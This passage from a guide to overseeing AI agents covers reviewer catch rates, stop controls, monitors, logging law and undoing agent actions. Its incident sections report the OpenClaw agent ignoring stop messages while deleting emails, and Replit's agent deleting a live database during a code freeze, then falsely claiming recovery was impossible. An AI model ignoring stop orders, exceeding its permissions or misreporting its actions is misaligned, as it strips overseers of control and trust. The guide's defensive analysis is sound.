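A second reviewer can help a lot if the two work independently. If there are 10 errors a day and each reviewer catches 60 per cent of them, each error has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of getting past both, so 1.6 a day get through on average. If each reviewer catches only 30 per cent, the average is 4.9.

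"Independently" means that the second person is no more likely to miss an error just because the first one did. This is unrealistic if both read the same summary written by the agent. Suppose that three of the ten errors leave no trace in the summary, for example because it lists the debts but not the debtor's date of birth. Neither reviewer can catch these three. To catch 60 per cent overall, each must catch six of the other seven, so the chance that both miss any given one of the seven is (1/7)², or about 2 per cent. On average, 3.14 errors a day then get through instead of 1.6. The second reviewer prevents less than one error a day, compared with 2.4 if the two were independent.

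The number of errors that get through per day is 10 × (0.16 + 0.24ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. In this example, ρ is about 0.64. At ρ = 1, the second reviewer catches no errors that the first one missed. The company can lower the correlation by giving the second reviewer the original documents and hiding both the agent's recommendation and the first reviewer's decision.

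This would double review time from 20 to 40 hours a day, only 10 fewer than the company would need to do the work without an agent.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green starts from reviewers' low catch rates and argues that people are unable to do what oversight rules expect of them. In his view, rules that require a human reviewer therefore legitimise flawed systems, because they create a false sense of security without fixing the flaws. They also let the agencies and suppliers responsible for a system blame the reviewer when the system causes harm.

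Reviewers' success varies too much between tasks to support a general claim that people can't do the job. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 8 per cent of the hidden mistakes in one task but 75 per cent in another. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, although they also paid less attention to the rest of the page. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that nobody should assume without testing that a reviewer will catch most errors, which is enough for the rest of Green's argument.

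Human review can legitimise a flawed system when managers overestimate how many errors it catches. Suppose the letting company's agent gives ten wrong answers a day, and the managers approve it because they believe the clerk catches 90 per cent of them. They expect one error a day to get through. If the clerk catches only 30 per cent, seven get through, six more than the managers meant to accept. The company also has a legal incentive to rely on the clerk, since meaningful review takes its decisions outside the restrictions of Article 22. The EDPS gives the medical example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors had too little time or understanding of the system to challenge its recommendations.

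However, this effect depends on nobody measuring the catch rate. If the company had to show before launch that its clerk catches only 30 per cent of errors, that figure would be a reason not to use the agent. Oversight rules can also be combined with other safeguards, as in the AI Act, which has separate accuracy requirements for high-risk systems.

The EDPS's discussion of blame refers to the researcher Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been watching a television show, but American investigators also faulted Uber for not making sure that the driver was paying attention. Under data protection law, the letting company is responsible to the applicant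 whatever the clerk did, so it can't shift its legal responsibility to the clerk. Inside the company, though, it is easier to blame the clerk who approved a wrong refusal than the manager who allowed 108 seconds per request.

Defenders of oversight are right that better-designed review can work, but this leaves open who has to prove that it does. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that organisations should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Green proposes a similar rule for governments and would also require public approval. This standard would require the letting company to test whether its clerk prevents harm before it uses the agent with real applicants.

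The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in 2026, goes further and advises against using a system at all while it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. It doesn't define "frequent", so ten corrections a day might qualify. The letting company should therefore fix what it can in software first, for example by automating the comparison of dates of birth. The clerk would then have fewer errors to look for, and a larger share of them would need human judgement.

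### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The EDPS's 2025 report and 2026 checklist recommend many measures to help reviewers. The checklist contains no test results, and the report supports most of the measures with reasons and examples rather than trials.

The EDPS recommends capping the number of cases per shift, giving reviewers no other tasks during review, and providing "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. A limit seems sensible given the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study, but the study didn't test whether a cap or a break would have prevented it. Yan's results suggest that fewer requests don't help when people see nothing wrong with the bad ones. The company could find its own limit by checking how the clerk's catch rate changes over a shift.

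Rotating reviewers between tasks to keep them from acting out of habit is only a recommendation. The 2025 report also repeats a proposal to limit supervisors' terms so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they supervise. Rotation could make reviewers less effective if it moves them away from what they know. For example, someone who has read payslips for years may be the only person at the company who notices a forged one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although these groups had only six and seven people respectively.

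Anthropic and Dissanayake and colleagues both relied on planted errors, which have been useful mainly for measuring reviewers' performance. It is less certain that they also improve it. Airport scanners insert fictional weapons into X-ray images and tell screeners at once whether they spotted them. The EDPS says this keeps screeners alert, but gives no figures. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28 per cent of the hidden mistakes in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results. All of them saw their results, so the improvement could also come from practice. If alertness really fades after a single correct task, the company would have to plant errors often, which would add to the clerk's workload.

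The checklist calls for independent review by more than one person when a decision has legal effects or a high impact. The 2025 report describes two versions: the second reviewer either checks the first reviewer's decision or decides without knowing it. The calculation above supports the latter, because a reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may defer to it. None of the experiments described here tested pairs of reviewers, so the figure of 1.6 errors a day is only a calculation.

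Explanations and training have been tested more directly. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, also cited by the EDPS, clinicians given wrong AI recommendations chose the right treatment less often when the recommendations came with simple explanations. The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. Showing people examples of the system's failures during training looks more promising, and the EDPS cites research in which it reduced automation bias. For the letting company, that would mean showing new clerks real files in which the agent had used a namesake's credit report.

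Override statistics can show where to look for problems, but they don't improve a review by themselves. Of the checklist's two measures, the error detection rate is more useful than override frequency. The professionals in the JRC experiment overrode the AI often and still discriminated, so a high override rate would have made their oversight look better than it was. Setting a target for overrides would be worse still, because the easiest way for a clerk to meet it is to change correct recommendations.

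## Monitoring and stopping a running agent

If the clerk misses an error, someone may still notice it while the agent is running. How much harm the error does depends on how soon they notice it and whether the company can actually stop the agent. By then, the agent may have handed tasks to other agents, queued messages to send and logged in to other organisations' systems.

### Monitoring, pausing, stopping and withdrawing access

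Monitoring means following what the agent does, live or through its logs, without intervening. Pausing suspends a task so it can resume later, while stopping ends it. Withdrawing access removes the credentials and permissions that let the agent use other systems. A company can do any of these without the others. A stopped agent may still have a valid key to the tenancy database. If the company withdraws the key without stopping the agent, the agent may look for another way to finish the task.

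| | Tasks delegated to other agents | Messages waiting to go out | Credentials in other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Needs a record of which agent started which | Needs a view of the queue as well as the agent | Needs the other systems' own access logs |
| Pausing | Must suspend the other agents too | Must hold the queue and recheck it before release | Can leave keys valid, which is risky in a long pause |
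| Stopping | Must end the other agents' tasks | Must cancel the messages | Leaves keys valid unless someone revokes them |
| Withdrawing access | Must cover any keys the agent passed on | Doesn't recall messages that a mail service already holds | Must reach every system, including other organisations' |

Pausing, which seems the mildest of these options, can do damage when the pause ends. On its status page, OpenAI described an incident involving ordinary infrastructure software, not an AI agent. A circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. If the letting company paused its agent on Friday and resumed it on Monday, a weekend's worth of refusals could go out within seconds,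 some to applicants who had since sent corrected payslips.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also cause harm. The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". If the letting company's agent updates an assessment by deleting the old entry and then writing a new one, a stop between the two steps leaves the applicant with no entry. The software should therefore finish the whole update or undo it before halting.

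### Closing the chat window

A chat window often only displays a task that is running somewhere else. If the agent runs on a supplier's server, closing the window may leave the agent and its delegated agents running, its queued tasks pending and its credentials active. Some products are built to react when the user leaves, as OpenAI's 2025 browsing agent did by pausing on sensitive sites.

Typing "stop" may not work either, as Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, found in February 2026. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a Mac mini, to an email inbox. In the account that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told to. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more,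 and the instruction to wait was lost.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked from a phone what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. Yue ran to the computer and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, could stop the agent only by ending all the computer's processes.

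The evidence for this is Yue's own posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records it as a reported event. The posts and screenshots don't establish why the stop messages failed. The model may have read them and continued, or the software may have held them back while a command was running. In either case, the software around the model should carry out a stop command instead of leaving it to the model.

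More careful instructions would not have been a reliable fix. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she found in the agent's files. Afterwards the agent apologised and promised not to do it again, but the next compaction could remove that promise just as easily.

Yue could at least reach the machine, but the letting company's agent runs on a supplier's servers, so the clerk can stop it only with a control that the supplier provides. The company may not be able to tell from public documents how well that control works. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Before buying, the company should ask whether the control also stops delegated tasks and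 queued messages, and then test it on fictitious applicants.

### A stop, step by step

Suppose the agent picks up an old mailing list by mistake and starts sending rejections to people who applied years ago. It has given half the list to a second agent. Together they send two messages a second to an outside mail service, which queues them briefly before delivering them.

A clerk who is reading a payslip probably won't notice the problem, but software can detect it by counting messages. The company normally sends 200 answers a day, so an alarm set to go off at 20 messages in one minute would rarely be false, and here it would go off after ten seconds. The software has to count both agents' messages together, or detection will take twice as long.

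The alert should go to a named person and include the agent's name, its assigned task and the rule it broke. That person needs the authority to act on it. If the clerk has to spend five minutes finding a manager, another 600 messages join the queue. The EDPS recommends giving operators "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, without fear of reprisal. It also recommends measuring how quickly they react.

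The software should halt new tool calls without waiting for the clerk. The layer that enforces the checkpoints can refuse every further call from this task, whichever agent makes it. The model may keep producing text, but the text has no effect if no tool runs.

Next, the company revokes the agents' credentials for the mail service, the tenancy database and the credit bureau. This is necessary because an agent may have started a program that uses a key without going through the layer that blocks tool calls. Revocation can take time because some systems accept a key until it expires, without checking whether the owner has cancelled it. A key valid for an hour may therefore work for up to an hour longer. Staff also need separate credentials, or revoking the agents' credentials will lock them out of the systems they have to inspect.

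The company can stop delegated agents only if it knows they exist. The ICO notes that short-lived agents, which an organisation starts for one task and then quickly removes, make oversight harder. The company can keep a register that links every agent to the one that started it, so that stopping the first also stops the rest. The AEPD recommends that agents not pass privileges to one another except in flows the organisation has defined in advance. This also limits how many keys the company has to find.

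The last step is to list what the agents have sent, what is still in progress and what they never started. Hundreds of refusals may still be waiting at the mail service, where the company can cancel them. Staff can also use the list as a starting point for undoing or correcting completed actions.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build agents on its models, describes a service that reviews a model's reasoning and actions. The service can block a conversation if it finds a potential problem, such as an unintended transfer of sensitive data. The review runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the service raises an alert. An alert with the status "paused" means that the block is in place, but doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. The developer has to stop sending further actions, avoid automatic retries, save the records and have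 the person responsible check what the agent changed.

The service's coverage also depends on technical choices that a letting company might not know about. OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically only if the developer's software preserves the conversation's context in certain ways. Otherwise, requests through the same interface can only trigger alerts. Requests through another interface, Chat Completions, get no such monitoring. The company should ask its supplier which case applies to its agent.

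### How much a 35-second delay matters

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a faster way to stop the models in the company's own research. A central system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. The person or system ordering the stop sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The software stores these permissions for a short time, which causes the delay that OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

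Unlike Yue's messages, this stop doesn't depend on the model following instructions. It also works if Control Room fails, because the software then refuses all requests by default. This default interrupts harmless jobs too, but it would be right for the letting company, since a day's delay in answering applicants does less harm than an agent nobody can stop.

If an agent sends two messages a second, 70 will go out during a 35-second delay. The letting agent normally takes 600 actions with outside effects over an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds, so usually no more than one would go out in that time. The danger is an agent that suddenly speeds up or has already written a program to send the messages. Such a program needs no further output from the model and may keep running after the model has stopped.

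The 35 seconds also exclude the time taken to notice the problem. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes in its internal monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the letting company took 30 minutes to notice its runaway mailing, the agents would hand over 3,600 messages before anyone ordered a stop and 70 more before it took effect. An instant stop would prevent less than 2 per cent of these messages. Limiting the email tool to one message a minute would reduce the total from 3,670 to about 31. This limit wouldn't slow normal work, in which the agent sends one answer every 2.4 minutes.

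Control Room covers research, so customers can't assume that their own agents will stop within 35 seconds. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI handles its public services separately and has other ways to take a model offline in an emergency.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

A circuit breaker stops an agent sooner because nobody has to notice the problem or decide to act. The AEPD suggests tripping it when an agent enters an infinite loop, departs from its goal, accesses data on a mass scale or tries to exchange large amounts of information. The agency also recommends escalation, in which the system hands control to a person when something looks risky, uncertain or unusual. Its examples include unauthorised access to personal data, repeated failed tool calls, and access to special category data that the task doesn't need.

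The choice between the two depends on how much judgement the case requires. An agent that has made the same call 500 times in a row should stop, whatever the reason. It is harder to tell whether an agent needed to open a medical certificate, since the applicant may have sent the certificate to explain a gap in earnings. In that case, the software could pause the application and refer the question to the clerk while the agent continues with the others.

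Assessing an application normally means opening one applicant's file, though a couple applying together may need two. To prevent mass access, the letting company could therefore use a circuit breaker that halts the agent when it tries to open a third file for the same application. If the company also wants an agent to compile monthly statistics from all the files, it should use a separate one with its own limit, because a shared limit high enough for the statistics would let the agent open every file while assessing a single application.

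Failed calls are more common. Suppose 2 per cent of the agent's 2,400 daily calls fail for harmless reasons, such as a slow connection. An alert for each failure would interrupt the clerk 48 times a day, and the clerk would soon stop reading the alerts. If an alert is sent only after three failures in a row, and failures are independent, chance would trigger one about every 52 working days (2,400 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.019 a day). Real failures tend to cluster, for instance when the credit bureau's system is down, so there would be more alerts than that, but most would be worth knowing about.

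Limits on single tasks miss small faults that repeat. If the agent opens the previous applicant's file each time it starts a new application, it opens only two files per application and never reaches the third, which would trigger the limit. After a day of 200 applications, it has looked at nearly 200 people's files without a reason. A daily total of about 400 files would reveal the fault.

Escalation also has to work when nobody answers. In OpenAI's internal system, as The Next Web describes it, classifiers pass suspicious activity to an automated investigator, which can page staff. If staff can't clear the concern in time, the run stops. The letting company could likewise halt its agent when an alert goes unanswered for 15 minutes. If the agent works through the night, the company needs someone on call or has to accept that the agent may be idle by morning.

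### Agents that monitor other agents

Fixed rules catch only what someone thought of in advance. The ICO suggests that, to cover more, organisations may need a separate monitoring system or agent that reads and interprets the logs and intervenes where necessary. The AEPD goes further, saying that supervision must be at least as automated as the processing it supervises.

A monitoring agent that reads only the letting agent's own summary of an application may see nothing wrong with a refusal based on a namesake's debts. It needs the log that the software writes for each tool call, and preferably the date of birth on the credit report. Visible reasoning is also an incomplete basis for monitoring, so the monitor should check what the agent did. It should run separately with its own credentials, because otherwise stopping the agent might disable both. It needs permission to read logs and halt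 tasks, but not to send messages or change records. At OpenAI, such monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

A monitoring agent doesn't count as human involvement, however well it works, because both the GDPR and UK law require a person to take part in the decision. The AI Act also requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems to "natural persons", as the European Commission's *Article 26* page shows.

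The letting company's monitor may well catch more errors than its clerk, given that Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. That is a good reason to use the monitor, but greater accuracy doesn't satisfy the legal test, which depends on whether a person took part in the decision. The test also protects a clerk's ability to consider facts missing from the file, such as a new job, and accuracy figures don't measure that ability.

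A monitor can still refer decisions to a person. If it flags 15 of the day's 200 recommendations and the clerk reviews them properly before they take effect, those 15 decisions have meaningful human involvement. The other 185 are solely automated, even if the monitor checked each one and found nothing wrong. For actions that aren't significant decisions, such as filing a document, a good monitor may be enough.

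### The personal data that oversight collects

To monitor the agent, the company has to record the agent's actions, most of which involve personal data. If the log includes every credit report, the company has a second copy of each one, often in a system that more people can read. Screenshots can capture still more because they include everything on the screen, such as an email from an applicant's former partner. A monitoring agent also creates new data when it marks someone's payslip as a possible forgery. When the supplier does the monitoring, another organisation's software reads the data too.

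The AI Act makes some of this logging compulsory. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, shows that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

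If the letting company's agent counts as high-risk, six months of logs would cover about 125 working days, 300,000 tool calls and 25,000 applicants. Most of these applicants will never rent from the company. Logging on this scale is hard to reconcile with data minimisation and with storage limitation, the GDPR's rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary.

The AI Act allows for this conflict, because its six-month minimum applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. The safer reading is that the company keeps the required logs for six months, and storage limitation determines how much longer it may keep them, if at all. The exception could also be read as permission to delete logs earlier, whenever the company no longer needs them, but the GDPR sets no fixed period for logs, so a company that deleted them after a month would have trouble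 citing a provision that required it.

There is more room to reduce what the logs contain. The Act prescribes specific content only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the input data that led to a match. Other high-risk systems must log events relevant to risk and monitoring, but this need not involve copying documents. The letting company could record that the agent retrieved report 8841 for application 312 at 10:42 and that the dates of birth didn't match. That would reveal the namesake error without storing anyone's debts in the log.

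Such a short entry is useful only for errors that the company foresaw. To investigate an unexpected error, staff may need the exact information the agent received. The AEPD recommends both keeping logs to the essentials and recording enough inputs, intermediate data and settings to repeat a decision. The company can partly do both by having the log refer to documents in the applicant's file instead of copying them. It could keep fuller records, including screenshots, for perhaps 30 days, and longer only for cases under investigation. At 20 working days a month, the detailed records would cover 4,000 applicants instead of 25,000. The company would be unable to fully reconstruct some older decisions, so the period should be long enough for most complaints to arrive.

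When one language model serves several tasks, the AEPD suggests recording only the source and type of each request in the model's own log, and keeping the content in a separate log for each task, with its own access rules and deletion date. Storing less data can also limit what a supplier is able to explain. OpenAI warns that its alerts may not include a reason when a customer has chosen to have none of its data retained, so the customer needs adequate records of its own.

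Masking limits what people see in the records that remain. The EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data that a reviewer doesn't strictly need. An engineer investigating a loop can work with application numbers instead of names, although the log is still personal data as long as the company can link the numbers to the names. The clerk who reviews a refusal needs the income and rent payments on a bank statement, but usually not the union dues. Someone does have to look at the dues if an applicant claims they influenced the refusal. The software could reveal the masked lines to a few authorised people and record who asked and why.

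Auditors can also expose fewer people's data by reading only a sample. The EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example and wants the sample to include different outcomes. For the letting company, that would mean reading 20 applications a day, including both acceptances and refusals.

The logs also contain data about the clerk, including how long each file stayed open, how fast the clerk responded to an alert and how often the clerk overrode the agent. The AEPD warns that such records can amount to a profile of an employee, but it also lists preventing abuse by staff as one purpose of traceability. The company needs some of this data to find out whether its reviews work, but team totals are often enough for that. Setting bonuses based on individual figures would be a new use of the data, and it would give clerks a reason to leave files open while they did something else.

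## Reversing actions and correcting data

After the letting company stops its agent, it has a list of what the agent changed, deleted and sent. It can respond to a mistake on that list by reversing the action, taking a compensating action, rectifying the personal data (correcting it if it is inaccurate or completing it if it is incomplete), or erasing the data so that nobody can use it again.

A company may be able to reverse one of an agent's actions but not another. Suppose the agent emails an applicant's bank statements to a stranger and then deletes the applicant's file. The company can restore the file from a backup within an hour, but that does not retrieve the emailed statements. The stranger may promise to delete them, but the company has no way to check. Restoring the backup can also undo an erasure. If the company erased another applicant's data last week and the backup is older,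 that applicant's file comes back too.

### Which actions the company can undo

| Class | Example | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent changes an applicant's income in the company's own records | Put back the earlier value |
| Reversible for a limited time | The agent deletes a file that the backups keep for 30 days | Restore it before the 30 days are up |
| Only compensable | The agent orders a credit report on the wrong person | Delete the report and ask the bureau to mark the enquiry as a mistake |
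| Irreversible | The agent sends bank statements to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete them and warn the applicant |

An action's class depends on what the agent does with the tool as well as on the tool itself. If the agent emails an applicant the wrong time for a viewing, a second email can correct the mistake, but nothing can undo emailing someone's new address to a violent former partner. When the company decides which tools need approval before use, it should therefore judge each tool by the worst thing it can do.

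The class can also change over time. An entry in the shared database is reversible until another agency reads it. After that, the company can still change the entry, but it can't undo what the agency has learned. Even a wrong income figure in the company's own records can't be fully reversed once the agent has refused the applicant because of it and someone else has moved in.

### Building in a way back

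The AEPD recommends planning how to reverse an agent's actions at the design stage, for instance when the agent can modify personal data. The simplest method is to let the agent prepare an action without completing it. If its email tool can only save drafts, a mistake in an email stays inside the company unless someone sends the draft.

Delayed sending needs less work from staff. The software accepts the agent's email but holds it for a set time, during which anyone can cancel it. In the runaway mailing, the agents handed over 3,670 messages in just over half an hour before the stop took effect. With a one-hour hold, all of them would still have been in the company's queue. On a normal day, the hold would keep about 25 answers waiting at any moment, and applicants would hardly notice. But the hold would not protect against a refusal based on a namesake's debts, because nobody is likely to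 discover that error within the hour.

For changes to records, version history is usually more useful than a backup. It keeps each earlier value of a field, with the time of the change and the person or agent that made it, so the company can correct one record without changing the others. A backup is a copy of the whole database at one moment. If the agent damages a single file in the morning and the clerk restores last night's backup at five o'clock, the company loses the day's work on 200 applications. The clerk can avoid this by restoring the backup to a separate place and copying only that file across. The agent's credentials must not give it access to the backups, or the same mistake could destroy both the records and their backups. The company also needs a list of past erasures, so that it can repeat them each time it restores a backup.

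Many systems make deletion reversible by hiding a record first and removing it weeks later. This protects applicants if an agent deletes the wrong file. But a record the company has "deleted" at an applicant's request may still exist, so erasure requests need a separate command that permanently removes the data.

Staff can use an action log to find everything that needs correcting if the log links each action to an application and records the recipient. Before launch, the company should define a compensating action for each tool that has outside effects. For the credit report, this is the request to the bureau. For the shared database, it is a corrected entry and a notice to every agency that has read the old one. For a wrong refusal, it is a new letter and, if the flat is still free, a hold on letting it. If nobody can think of a compensating action for a tool, the company should treat the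 tool's effects as irreversible.

Compensating actions can also go wrong. If the connection fails after the software has sent a correction, an automatic retry could send it twice, so the software should check the log before resending. A faulty correction sent to a whole mailing list could do as much harm as the original mistake, so corrections need the same limits as the original action.

### The Replit deletion

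In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds software from a user's descriptions, deleted a live database and then wrongly told its user that nobody could restore it. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business.

SaaStr reported that the database held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent could still reach the live data because the development version of the app used the same database.

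The agent said that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. In a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all. According to SaaStr, the false statement nearly prevented the recovery, and the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. SaaStr calls the recovery successful but does not say how many records were restored.

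Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. Most other details come from Lemkin, who did not publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, according to The Stack. The Stack also doubts that such a hastily built project should be called "production". According to Fortune (2025), the agent's response to questioning was that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence of the cause because a language model can generate a plausible explanation for almost anything.

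A few days later, Vanlightly came across a similar case in which another agent, Gemini CLI, had deleted a user's files.

According to Replit's documentation, a published app now uses a production database, while the editor and the agent's sessions use a separate development database. Replit also saves snapshots of a project, which it calls checkpoints. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that returning to a checkpoint restores the files, the conversation and the agent's memory, but by default leaves the database as it is. Users can choose to include the development database. Restoring the production database is a separate procedure.

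Someone who clicks "rollback" could therefore believe that it has restored lost customer records when it has restored only the program. Before launch, the letting company should delete a fictitious applicant's file, restore it and time the restoration. During a real incident, staff should follow written instructions based on that test and ignore the agent's statements about recovery.

### A false eviction in four places

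Suppose a former landlord's reference says that a tenancy "ended early at my request". The landlord had sold the flat, but the agent infers that the applicant was evicted and saves this in its memory. It also writes the claim in the applicant's file, mentions it in an email to the prospective landlord, and adds it to the database that other agencies use. A week later, the applicant complains and a reviewer finds the mistake.

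| Where the claim is | What the reviewer can correct | What others must do | What nobody can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | The entry and everything the agent derived from it | The supplier clears any copies it holds | Decisions the agent has already based on the claim |
| The company's records | The reason the tenancy ended | Colleagues correct any copies they made | A viewing the applicant missed because of the claim |
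| Email to the landlord | Nothing in the email itself, but the reviewer can send a correction | The landlord deletes the email and tells anyone who received it | What the landlord read and concluded |
| Shared database | The company's own entry | The other agencies correct their copies | Flats those agencies have let to someone else |

The order of the corrections matters. If the reviewer corrects the file first, the agent may read its memory the next morning and write the eviction back into the file. If the reviewer then clears the memory but forgets the shared database, the agent may find the claim there and treat it as confirmation from an outside source. The reviewer should block the agent from using the applicant's data until all the copies are correct. *MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing agent memory that follows the same order. The system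 first withdraws every affected memory, then rebuilds and checks the replacements.

Correcting the entry in the shared database is better than deleting it, because deletion would leave a gap in the applicant's history, which another agency's agent might count against them. The reference letter needs no correction, because it was true. The correction to the landlord has to be specific, such as "this applicant has no eviction on record with us, and the earlier tenancy ended because the flat was sold". If the message only said "Please disregard our earlier assessment", the landlord would have to guess what was wrong. Even with a specific correction, the landlord may remain suspicious.

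The error in this case is fairly easy to correct because it came from one letter and the log shows where it went. The ICO, which also uses a letting company as its example, expects that future agents could draw on vast numbers of data sets and make inferences from them. The company would then struggle to find either the original error or its effects.

### Correcting, erasing and telling recipients

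Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a controller correct inaccurate data about them without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of their own. The controller must normally respond within a month, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. Under the accuracy principle, a controller that knows about an error should not wait for a request to correct it. While the controller checks disputed data, the person can ask it to restrict the data under Article 18, which means it may store the data but generally not use it.

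It is harder to decide whether a judgement is inaccurate than whether a factual record is. The ICO notes that UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", which clearly covers a record of an eviction that never happened. If the agent had also labelled the applicant "unreliable", the company might argue that the label is an opinion and there is nothing to correct. That argument is weak when the opinion is based on the false eviction record, and the company should at least reassess the applicant without it.

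Article 17 lets people have their data erased on certain grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs it or has processed it unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for data that the controller must keep by law or needs for legal claims. An applicant who wants compensation may prefer the company to keep proof of what its agent wrote. The company can then move the false claim to a restricted record of the incident, where the agent cannot read it and staff can see that it is false.

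Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the applicant asks, the controller must also tell them who the recipients are. For the eviction entry, the recipients are the landlord and the agencies that received it. The company can meet these duties only if it knows who they are, so the database should record who reads each entry. The agencies are controllers of their own copies and must correct them. They would have no reason to reconsider a refusal without the notice, although the company cannot force them to do so.

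### When a mistaken disclosure is a reportable breach

An inaccurate email is not necessarily a personal data breach. If the false email about the eviction went to the landlord whom the company meant to inform, it violates the accuracy principle but is probably not a breach, because the disclosure was authorised. If the agent misdirected the email to the landlord of a different flat, that would be a breach even if everything in it were true.

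Whether the company must report a breach depends on the risk. If a message gives the wrong applicant somebody's viewing time, the risk may be almost nil, and the company then only has to record the breach internally. If it sends bank statements to a stranger, it normally has to report the breach within the 72-hour limit. The risk is lower when the company can rely on the recipient, such as its own solicitor, to delete the file, but the incident is still a breach.

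Temporarily losing access to data can also be a breach. If an agent deleted the letting company's database and staff restored it within an hour, the company would have to record the incident but would probably not have to report it. If the outage lasted a week and applicants lost flats because of it, the company would be more likely to have to report it.

Reconstructing what an agent did can take longer than the three days the GDPR allows for reporting a breach, but the company, as controller, can report what it knows and supply the rest later. The supplier that hosts the agent must tell the company about a breach without undue delay. It is less clear when the company becomes "aware" if a monitoring agent raises an alert at night and nobody reads it until morning. Counting from the alert is safer, since a company should not gain time by reading its alerts late.

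The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and raise the threshold for reports. The current rules apply until a new law takes effect.

### Why corrections fail in agent memory

Of the four places in the eviction example, the agent's memory may be the hardest to correct, even though the company controls it. After the agent saves "evicted", it may write a summary of the week's applications that mentions the eviction, then a profile that calls the applicant "high-risk". It also stores embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text and let the agent search its memory. Each of these can retain the claim, and so can last night's backup. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), most forgetting methods for agents only make old memories less likely to be retrieved. Where users can delete an item, the summaries and embeddings derived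 from it remain.

An agent can keep making mistakes after a wrong fact in its memory is corrected if the conclusions it drew from that fact remain. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent answered 462 questions after such a correction. It got 90.7 per cent right with the old conclusion still in memory and 99.6 per cent without it. When an unrelated statement of the same length replaced the conclusion, the agent got 99.1 per cent right, so the conclusion's content caused the harm, not the extra text. The longer the researchers waited before correcting the fact, the more conclusions the agent drew from it, and the less it helped to correct the fact alone.

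#### Asking the agent to forget

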